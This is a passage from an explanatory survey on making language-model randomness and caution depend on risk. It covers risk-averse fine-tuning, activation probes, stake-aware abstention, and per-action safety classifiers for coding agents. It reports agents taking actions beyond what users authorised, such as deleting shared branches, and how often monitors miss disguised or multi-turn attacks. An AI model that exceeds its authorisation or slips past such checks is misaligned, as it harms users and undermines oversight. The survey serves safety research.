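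Demski agreed that low entropy hinders learning in ordinary reinforcement learning. Such systems usually keep one best estimate rather than a set of competing hypotheses to test, so they rely on randomness instead of deliberate experiments. His objection doesn't weaken the practical case for preserving entropy, but it shows that the case depends on how developers currently train models.

A trained language model can explore deliberately even with greedy decoding. An agent unsure about a command can run it on a copy of the data first, and a model asked for ten different titles can list them in a single answer. But Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent exploring with a coherent plan may do more harm than one acting at random, because consistently following a bad plan can cause more damage than isolated mistakes.

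## Can training make a model's randomness depend on risk?

Training can give one model two levels of randomness and let the prompt switch between them. Separately, "risk-averse" training can make a model more likely to avoid its worst answers. No published method appears to combine the two so that randomness falls as risk rises. Risk-averse training changes which answers a model prefers, and it can make the model's output more random.

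### Two modes in one model

*Policy Split* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to work in a normal mode and a high-entropy mode, using the same weights for both. A system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the user's message, switches on the high-entropy mode by telling the model to explore unusual lines of thought while keeping its final answer accurate. Without training, the prompt had almost no effect on entropy, changing the original Qwen3-8B's average from 0.45 to 0.43 bits per token (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

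During training, the model answers each mathematics problem several times in each mode, and a program checks the answers. The objective for normal mode is correctness alone. As in GRPO, each answer receives an advantage $A$, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. In high-entropy mode, each token also earns a bonus for being unlikely:

$$b_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log \pi_{\text{high}}(y_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \pi_{\text{normal}}(y_t)$$

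This rewards tokens that are rare in high-entropy mode, which spreads out its distribution, and tokens that are rare in normal mode, which pushes the two modes apart. After rescaling $b_t$ across the group to get $B_t$, the advantage becomes

$$\tilde{A}_t = A + 0.03 \cdot \text{clip}\left(B_t,\ \pm\tfrac{|A|}{2}\right)$$

With this limit, the bonus can change an advantage by at most 1.5%, so a wrong answer never earns a reward for being unusual. Each answer then trains both modes, so normal mode can learn from correct solutions that only high-entropy mode produced, and high-entropy mode trains on enough ordinary correct answers to stay coherent.

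The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy is an average over tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. GPT-5 scored the creativity of short stories from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Right at least once in 8 | Entropy (bits) | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | – | 0.45 | 57.7 |
| GRPO | 74.3% | – | 0.44 | 55.3 |
| Policy Split, normal | 75.2% | 84.9% | 0.70 | 57.9 |
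| Policy Split, high-entropy | 71.5% | 86.5% | 0.88 | 62.5 |

In high-entropy mode, the model is less accurate on a single attempt but solves more problems when given eight attempts and writes more creative stories. This trade-off is reasonable when mistakes do little harm.

Training also raised the entropy of normal mode by more than half, although nothing in that mode's objective rewarded entropy. The shared weights and shared answers probably transferred some of the randomness from the other mode. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, normal-mode entropy almost doubled, from 0.42 to 0.82 bits, and the two modes differed by only 0.07 bits. A developer who used this method to make a model more creative in low-risk contexts would therefore also make it more random in high-risk ones, unless the decoder used a low temperature there.

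### Letting risk choose the mode

To adapt the method, a designer would first need a mode with low entropy. One option is to make the weight on entropy depend on risk:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{reward}\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\lambda(r(x))\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid x))\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ is positive at low risk and negative at high risk. Yao and colleagues tried something similar by adding a small entropy penalty to the normal mode of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Entropy fell from 0.82 to 0.65 bits, still well above the original model's, and accuracy fell from 56.8% to 56.1%. They also told the trained 8-billion-parameter model to be less random, an instruction it had never seen in training, and its entropy fell only from 0.70 to 0.68 bits. A low-entropy mode would therefore need its own training, and perhaps should not learn from the other mode's answers.

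The designer can't simply widen the gap with a larger bonus either. When the researchers raised the weight from 0.03 to 0.1, the smaller model's entropy reached 1.54 bits and its accuracy fell to 49.2%.

The reward would also have to measure harm. It now measures only whether a mathematics answer is correct. Without a harm score, an entropy penalty could make a harmful answer even more likely if it is already the model's most likely answer.

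Finally, a risk assessor would have to choose the mode, which a person now does by writing the system prompt. A reworded version of the high-entropy prompt, also unseen in training, raised entropy half as much as the original. Nobody tested whether the same words work in a user's message, but if they do, a user could switch the model into its more random mode. A signal that only the server can send would be safer.

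### Training on the worst answers

A different approach makes the model's caution adjustable. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, let users choose how much weight a model gives to its worst answers. The measure they use is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. For a reward $Z$, where higher is better,

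$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[Z \mid Z \le q_\alpha\right]$$

where a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes fall at or below $q_\alpha$. Suppose ten answers to a prompt score 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 2 and −4. Their mean is 6.8, but their CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ is the mean of the last two, which is −1. At $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the ordinary mean.

An equivalent formula is easier to use in training:

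$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_\eta \left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\eta - Z,\ 0)\right]\right\}$$

$\eta$ is a threshold that a small extra network learns to predict. Answers above the threshold all count the same, and answers below it lose value in proportion to their shortfall. In the example, $\eta=8$ gives an average shortfall of 1.8, and $8 - 1.8/0.2 = -1$.

For each training prompt, the researchers draw $\alpha$ from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and score the answers with the matching CVaR. The reward includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. To make $\alpha$ an input, they add five sets of weight changes, $\Delta W_k$, to the layers that combine information from different tokens. A small network turns $\alpha$ into mixing proportions $m_k(\alpha)$:

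$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{original}} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} m_k(\alpha)\,\Delta W_k$$

After training, a user can set $\alpha$ as easily as a temperature, and can choose values between those used in training. Writing $\alpha$ into the prompt worked less well, even when the researchers trained the model to respond to it.

### Does harm in the tail fall?

Harm in the tail falls a great deal by the researchers' own measure. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt and, for $\alpha=0.2$, averaged the worst 13. The table gives the results for Pythia-70M, a very small model. A learned model of harmfulness produced the safety score, and a classifier estimated the probability that a text was toxic.

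| Training | Safety score, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | 46.0% |
| Fixed $\alpha=0.9$ | 5.57 | 29.2% |
| Fixed $\alpha=0.1$ | 8.48 | 10.5% |
| Adjustable, set to 0.2 | 8.54 | 10.5% |

The safety results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, rising from −2.70 to 8.68 for the adjustable model. The comparison with $\alpha=0.9$ is the most informative because that setting is close to ordinary training on the mean, which the researchers did not include as a baseline.

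They also varied the setting $\alpha$ of one trained model while always measuring the worst 20% of its answers. The setting controlled how bad these answers were, since raising $\alpha$ from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered their safety score from 8.55 to 6.12 and increased their toxicity from 10.5% to 15.6%.

The scoring models used in training also produced these test scores, so some of the gain could come from the model exploiting their flaws. A separate language model acting as judge also preferred the adjustable model to the untrained one, but no humans rated the answers.

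The reason to choose a high $\alpha$ is less clear. When Liu and colleagues measured the worst 80% of answers, which is close to the average, the model trained at $\alpha=0.1$ still scored higher on safety than the one trained at 0.9 (9.14 versus 8.74). Maximum caution therefore seemed to have no downside on this test. They suggest higher values for casual conversation and creative writing, where caution could reduce helpfulness or diversity, but the safety tests did not measure either of these.

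CVaR can also fail to help where a model usually gives harmful answers. Suppose a safe answer scores 1, a harmful one scores 0, and the probability of harm is $h$. Then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max\left(1 - \frac{h}{\alpha},\ 0\right)$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, reducing $h$ from 5% to 1% raises CVaR from 0.5 to 0.9, while the mean rises only from 0.95 to 0.99. But reducing $h$ from 80% to 20% leaves CVaR at zero, so the objective does not reward this large improvement. Scores that distinguish degrees of harm, like those in the experiment, lessen the problem because making the worst answers less harmful raises CVaR.

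The user sets $\alpha$, and the method does not infer it from the prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing it is an unsolved problem. For medical, legal and emergency uses, they recommend that developers restrict it to a tested range and keep human oversight.

### Caution at every token

*Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk measure at each token instead of once to the whole answer. The measure is nested, meaning that the risk at one token is calculated from the risk of the tokens that could follow it.

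Nesting makes the measure more cautious. Suppose an answer has two steps, and each independently goes wrong half the time. Harm with a cost of 1 occurs only if both go wrong. The average cost is 0.25 over all complete answers and 0.5 over the worst half of them. A nested measure instead takes the worst half at each step, starting with the second. If the first step has gone wrong, the worst half of second steps all cause harm, so the cost is 1. The worst half of first steps are the ones that go wrong, so the nested cost of the whole answer is also 1.

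Training has two stages, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The safety stage makes tokens less likely if they lead to high risk-adjusted costs, and it penalises departures from the first stage's model. The researchers tested two risk measures, CVaR and the entropic risk measure, which gives exponentially more weight to larger costs.

Their evidence on rare harmful answers comes from 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies. DeepSeek-R1 scored how harmless each model's answers were, and the researchers plotted the spread of scores for each type of harm. Their method's scores had a narrower spread than those of the alternatives, with competitive averages. However, they did not report how often the rare harmful answers occurred, and 83 prompts are too few to measure that. Even if a model answered all of them safely, its true failure rate on such prompts could be as high as 3.5%. Angell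 and colleagues, by comparison, needed thousands of samples per request to find many of the failures they reported.

A second test used records of 569 interactions from the R-Judge benchmark and measured how well Llama-3-8B detects harmful behaviour.

| Training | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 39.7% |
| Stepwise, no risk measure | 83.0% | 22.9% |
| Stepwise, CVaR | 81.0% | 49.1% |
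| Stepwise, entropic | 91.0% | 30.8% |

The CVaR version has the best balance but still raises a false alarm on about half the safe cases. Detecting danger is also a different skill from avoiding it, and closer to what a risk assessor does.

### Why caution and low randomness are different aims

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues aimed to reduce entropy, and their objectives don't require it. The following three policies for the same prompt show why.

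| Policy | Entropy (nats) | Mean score | CVaR, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one answer that scores 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fifty equally likely answers that score 8 | 3.9 | 8 | 8 |
| One answer that scores 10 (90%), one that scores −10 (10%) | 0.33 | 8 | 0 |

The most random policy's worst outcomes are the least bad, because all its answers are safe. A risk-averse objective would favor it over the other two policies, while an entropy penalty would discourage it.

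Training can also change which token a model ranks first, which adjusting the temperature cannot do. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the model was asked how to make a poison to kill someone. At $\alpha=0.2$, it refused and advised against making poison for any purpose. At $\alpha=0.8$, it also began by refusing but added that any attempt should take place under professional supervision. Changing $\alpha$ changed what the model recommended, which lowering the temperature would not reliably do. A developer could use both controls, training the model to prefer safe answers in risky contexts and then lowering the temperature so that it gives them consistently.

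Like $\alpha$, the "safety temperature" in *UpSafe°C* changes which answers are most likely, because it changes how strongly the model's safety modules act.

### When risk aversion raises entropy

*RiskPO* argues that risk-averse training preserves entropy better than training on the mean reward. The risk here is error risk, since the reward measures only whether an answer is correct. According to the paper, training on the mean mostly reinforces answers that are already likely. The model also learns nothing from the hardest questions, because when all its answers to a question are wrong, they get the same score and an advantage of zero.

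The proposed objective ignores differences among the best results and gives extra weight to the worst. Binary scores would leave little to rank, so the method groups questions into bundles and scores each bundle by its number of correct answers. The model can then learn from the difference between a bundle with one correct answer and a bundle with none.

Cui and colleagues used a covariance rule under which entropy falls when likely answers have high advantages and rises when they have low ones. Suppose good, middling and bad answers score 2, 1 and 0. A simple risk-averse version gives good and middling answers the same advantage and doubles the penalty for bad ones, so their advantages are 0, 0 and −2. The table shows the change in entropy per unit of step size.

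| Probability of good / middling / bad | Training on the mean | Risk-averse training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | −0.46 | −0.30 |
| 10% / 20% / 70% | +0.46 | +0.62 |

Risk-averse training leaves entropy higher on both problems. On the easy problem, it no longer reinforces the most likely answer over the middling one. On the hard problem, the model gives a wrong answer high probability, and risk-averse training penalises that answer more strongly, which spreads probability to the others.

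But if the penalty for bad answers on the easy problem were more than about three times its original size, entropy would fall faster than under training on the mean. The theoretical analysis in *RiskPO* assumes that each complete answer has its own adjustable score and a fixed reward. In a real network, answers share parameters, so changing the probability of one answer changes the probabilities of others too. The paper reports better results than GRPO in mathematics, code and reasoning about images, but that doesn't by itself confirm the explanation.

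Risk-seeking training can also raise entropy. It gives extra credit to the best outcomes, so a rare success can receive a large boost, and by the covariance rule, boosting an unlikely answer raises entropy. In practice, however, making RS-GRPO, the method from *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, more risk-seeking did not steadily raise entropy. Since both risk-averse and risk-seeking objectives can preserve entropy, a developer who wants a particular level of randomness has to measure and control it directly.

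### Entropy as a count of safe options

More entropy can even mean more safety. In *Viability of Future Actions*, an entropy bonus kept simulated agents away from places such as cliff edges. An agent choosing among $n$ safe and equally good actions has an entropy of at most $\log n$. Suppose one route runs along a cliff and leaves two safe moves at each of ten steps, while another crosses open ground and leaves four. The total entropy is at most $10\log 2 = 6.9$ nats on the first route and $10\log 4 = 13.9$ on the second. If the bonus is 0.1 points of reward per nat, the agent will choose open ground as long as its reward there, before the bonus, is less than 0.69 points lower than on the cliff route.

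This agent's randomness also depends on risk in the way the general scheme is meant to produce, but without a separate assessor. The agent behaves more predictably near the cliff because it has few safe moves there, while on open ground it can vary its path freely.

However, the mechanism works only if fatal moves don't count as options. If the agent could choose any of the four moves at the cliff edge, including the two that lead over it, the entropy bonus would be the same on both routes. Language models have this problem because nothing removes harmful continuations from their options. A half-written recipe for poison may have as many plausible next words as a recipe for soup, so a bonus for future entropy wouldn't train the model to avoid the poison recipe.

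The idea might transfer better to an agent that chooses from a fixed set of commands, with software that blocks the destructive ones. The agent would earn a smaller bonus in situations where most of its commands were blocked, and could learn to avoid those situations. But the software would have to recognise destructive commands reliably, and the bonus would have to count distinct actions, not different wordings of the same action. No experiment appears to have tested this with a language model.

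## How well can risk be assessed before the model answers?

Existing assessors rank conversations by their stakes fairly well, but they miss about half of the high-stakes ones when a developer tolerates few false alarms. Telling a model the stakes does little to improve its decisions. For agents, assessing only the prompt is not enough, because the danger may first appear many steps later.

### Severity as well as topic

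A question about paracetamol overdoses may come from a student revising for an exam or from a parent whose child has just swallowed the tablets. A wrong answer to the parent could kill the child. An assessor therefore has to recognise the topic and also estimate how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is.

Coarse risk scales can hide large differences in expected harm. The rubric for agents in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives the same score to an action that possibly led to a severe outcome and one that likely led to a mild outcome. If "possibly" means 10%, "likely" means 80%, and the severe outcome is 1,000 times as bad as the mild one, the first action's expected harm is 125 times the second's.

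Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a finer scale for the actions of the company's coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. A separate scale records how explicitly the user asked for the action. But a model assigned these grades after the sessions had ended, whereas an assessor that sets the temperature has to predict them before the model answers.

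### Probes that detect high stakes

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained small classifiers to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. They used GPT-4o to write the training examples. It generated situations, then wrote messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages, because direct requests for examples had produced texts with words that gave away the stakes. GPT-4o also rated the stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded examples rated 4 to 7 or given an uncertain rating.

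Their preferred probe reads the activations $a_t$ of Llama-3.3-70B at each token $t$ and computes, in essence,

$$r = \sigma\left(\frac{\sum_t e^{q^\top a_t}\; v^\top a_t}{\sum_t e^{q^\top a_t}}\right)$$

The learned vector $v$ scores how serious each token seems, and $q$ determines how much that token counts. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe needs about a million times less computation than a separate language model used as a classifier.

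The probe transferred well from synthetic data to six outside datasets, which included medical notes, tool use and mental-health texts. It scored a random high-stakes example above a random low-stakes one about 92% of the time. But with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes examples, the probe caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would operate noticeably improved how well it ranked examples.

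Real traffic is probably harder to classify, because the researchers removed ambiguous cases from the test sets too. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probe may partly have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes. The probe also flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery because it mentioned "emergency exit doors", and it could miss real danger in jokes or behind phrases such as "responsible money laundering".

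The probe also tended to underestimate the stakes compared with GPT-4o's ratings. A gate can compensate with a lower threshold, but a rule that converts the score into a temperature would set the temperature too high. The training labels were only "high" and "low", so the probe wasn't trained to distinguish a serious mistake from a catastrophe.

Later work has improved parts of the method. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same training data and reached 95% on the ranking measure, but in cross-validation, which doesn't test transfer to new domains. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that a few dangerous examples may be enough to train a probe if a developer has plenty of harmless ones, which would help with rare dangers. However, one of its test tasks was spam detection, which is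 easy for modern models.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes for Gemini, its main language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes target harmful requests rather than high stakes, but their errors show how much accuracy depends on the form of the prompt.

| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
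|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A standard attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of the attacks in very long prompts. The selected probe avoids this by scoring every ten-token stretch and taking the highest score, so thousands of harmless tokens can't lower the score of a short harmful request. Sending the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide.

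Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting makes sense if a flag blocks the user. If a flag only lowers the temperature, a developer could choose a lower threshold and catch more risky prompts.

### Do models act on the stakes they are given?

A developer might instead describe the stakes and let the model decide how careful to be. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving six models multiple-choice questions with stated rewards and penalties. A correct answer earned $s_{\text{cor}}$ points, a wrong one earned $s_{\text{inc}}$, which was negative, and a refusal earned zero. A model that is correct with probability $p$ should answer only if

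$$p > \frac{-s_{\text{inc}}}{s_{\text{cor}} - s_{\text{inc}}}$$

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 8 for a wrong one, the model needs to be 89% confident for answering to be worthwhile. If the reward is 8 and the penalty is 1, it needs only 11% confidence, so even a random guess among four options, with a 25% chance of being right, is worthwhile.

The table gives average scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refused every question would score 0.

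| Prompt | Reward 1, penalty 8 | Reward 8, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes not mentioned | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Stakes stated | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Answer, confidence and decision in separate prompts | −1.31 | 0.36 |

Telling the models the stakes barely helped. When a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, they refused only 6% to 42% of questions. When offered the same choice as a pure gamble, with no question to answer, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could therefore reason about the stakes but mostly failed to do so while answering a question. Splitting the task into separate prompts helped where errors were heavily penalized but made the models refuse unnecessarily where errors were lightly penalized, so Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse in low-risk settings.

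Newer models have the same weakness. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the stated penalty for errors from 0.1 to 100 points and found that ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, continued to answer almost everything. They then asked each model for its confidence and used a separate step to withhold answers whose confidence was too low for the penalty. On a very hard exam with high penalties, this improved all ten models' scores. GPT-5 nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and a model that never answered would score exactly zero.

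Prompt wording can influence abstention more than the stakes do. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the stated confidence threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Moon notes that frontier models in an earlier study did abstain more as the threshold rose, but not enough to do better at high thresholds than always abstaining.

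An outside threshold can also be unreliable. When Moon calibrated a threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse at the 75% level than offering the option to abstain. Another approach is to train models for different levels of risk. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) did this using reinforcement learning with fixed penalties for wrong answers. These models outperformed a single model trained to adapt to whatever penalty it was given.

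In all these tests, the prompt states the stakes as numbers. Real users describe a situation instead, and *ContextAdapt* (2026) found that models respond unevenly to such descriptions. Overall, they behaved appropriately in 94% of high-stakes scenarios and 83% of low-stakes ones. But in one group of scenarios, 10 of 12 models did worse when the stakes were high, apparently because they became more willing to disclose information. A developer therefore has good reason to keep both the risk estimate and the temperature rule outside the model.

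### What an assessor's errors cost

Suppose a service receives 10,000 prompts, of which 1% are risky. Its assessor catches 90% of the risky prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It therefore makes 585 prompts deterministic, of which 90 are risky and 495 are not, and it misses 10 risky ones. If sampling gives a harmful answer in 8% of risky cases and greedy decoding in 2%, the number of harmful answers prevented is

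$$90 \times (0.08 - 0.02) = 5.4$$

The assessor would reduce the number of harmful answers from 8 to 2.6. At its 1% false-alarm threshold, the probe from McKenzie and colleagues would catch 43 risky prompts, wrongly flag 99 and prevent about 2.6 harmful answers.

Using greedy decoding for every prompt would prevent 6, slightly more than the assessor does. The benefit of the assessor is that 9,415 prompts keep their variety, at a cost of 0.6 additional harmful answers. Let one harmful answer cost $H$ and the loss of variety on one prompt cost $v$. The assessor is better than sampling everywhere if $5.4H > 585v$, and better than greedy decoding everywhere if $0.6H < 9{,}415v$. Together these give

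$$108\,v < H < 15{,}700\,v$$

The developer should leave the temperature unchanged if harm matters less than this, and lower it for everyone if harm matters more. The calculation depends on greedy decoding being safer. If greedy decoding gave harmful answers in 10% of risky cases, a good assessor would cause 1.8 more harmful answers.

Counting prompts also ignores how severe the harm is. Suppose harm on 10 of the 100 risky prompts would be 100 times as bad as on the others. Of two assessors that each catch 90% of the risky prompts, one that misses those 10 prevents 5.4 units of harm, while one that misses 10 of the others prevents 64.8.

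### Stronger responses to a flag

Once an assessor has flagged a prompt, a developer can do more than lower the temperature. The next table compares three ways of handling flagged prompts, using the same 585 prompts for each and assuming that refusing is always harmless and that the stronger model gives a harmful answer in 1% of risky cases.

| Response | Harmful answers prevented | Price |
|---|---|---|
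| Greedy decoding | 5.4 | 585 answers lose variety |
| Stronger model | 6.3 | 585 answers cost more to produce |
| Refusal | 7.2 | 585 users get no answer |

People can be poor reviewers. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the company's automatic classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. At 13.6%, a reviewer would stop only about one of the 7.2 harmful answers in the example. Anthropic was testing its own product, though, and a specialist who saw only a few flagged cases would probably do better.

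The case for lowering the temperature is that most people who send flagged prompts need an answer. In the example, 495 of the 585 flagged prompts are false alarms, and many of the other 90 are legitimate too. Any good assessor should flag the prompt from the parent whose child has swallowed tablets, but a refusal could do serious harm, while greedy decoding still gives the parent an answer.

Relative costs can settle when to refuse. According to *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), a system should tolerate errors up to a rate of

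$$\alpha^* = \frac{c_{\text{abstain}}}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

With greedy decoding, 1.8 of the 585 flagged prompts (0.3%) still produce a harmful answer. Refusing all 585 is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is more than 325 times as bad as a refusal. This is easily true for instructions for a biological weapon, but probably not for harmful answers to most medical questions. A developer could use greedy decoding above a low risk threshold, and refuse or involve a specialist above a much higher threshold.

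A direct comparison would apply each response to the same flagged prompts and measure the resulting harm. Anthropic's experiment did not vary the temperature, and Wu and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout their main tests, so neither study provides this comparison. Howard and colleagues came closer when they compared their gate with *SafeDecoding*. They found that pushing a model towards refusal stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

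### Why agents need repeated checks

With an agent, a harmless prompt can lead to a dangerous action many steps later. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from real incidents. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of code. The agent listed the branches on a shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. An assessor that read only the user's request would have had little reason to flag the request.

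The assessor must therefore judge each consequential action just before the agent carries it out. *ToolSafe* (2026) writes this as

$$y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, \mathcal{T})$$

where $a_t$ is the proposed action, $H_t$ the history so far, $u$ the user's request and $\mathcal{T}$ the descriptions of the available tools. The history matters because the same delete command may be routine in one task and disastrous in another. Danger in the history doesn't make every action unsafe, either. As *StepGuard* (2026) points out, an agent may read a malicious instruction and correctly ignore it.

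Repeated checks also make at least one false alarm more likely. Claude Code's classifier uses a fast filter that wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower check of the flagged actions reduces that rate to 0.4%. If errors are independent, a task with 50 harmless actions has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm with the filter alone and an 18% chance with both stages.

The slower check also lets more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, compared with 6.6% for the filter alone. With so few cases, the true rate for the full system could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

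Risk assessors do worse on harder tests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the system missed 81% of dangerous actions in a stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which bypass the classifier. This account is second-hand, but it shows that an assessor's accuracy depends heavily on which actions reach it.

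Reversibility is a more concrete guide to severity. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for a sequence of steps to undo each proposed action and blocks the action if its reversibility score is too low. The system improved task scores for four of six agents on airline bookings, but for only 8 of the 18 combinations of agent and domain overall. The task scores measure completion, so they don't show how much harm the system prevented.

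Lowering the temperature helps less with agents than with chatbots. An assessor sees a proposed action only after the model has sampled it, so the server would have to discard the action and generate another with greedy decoding. That may not help. For example, if the agent has already chosen the wrong branches to delete, deleting them may be its most probable next step.

Blocking an agent also does less harm than refusing someone who needs an answer, because the agent can usually try something else. The method in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) lets an agent either refuse or propose a safer action, which the assessor then checks again. Claude Code works similarly and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm usually leads to just one extra attempt, so blocking is a better first response than greedy decoding when an agent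 is about to do something irreversible.
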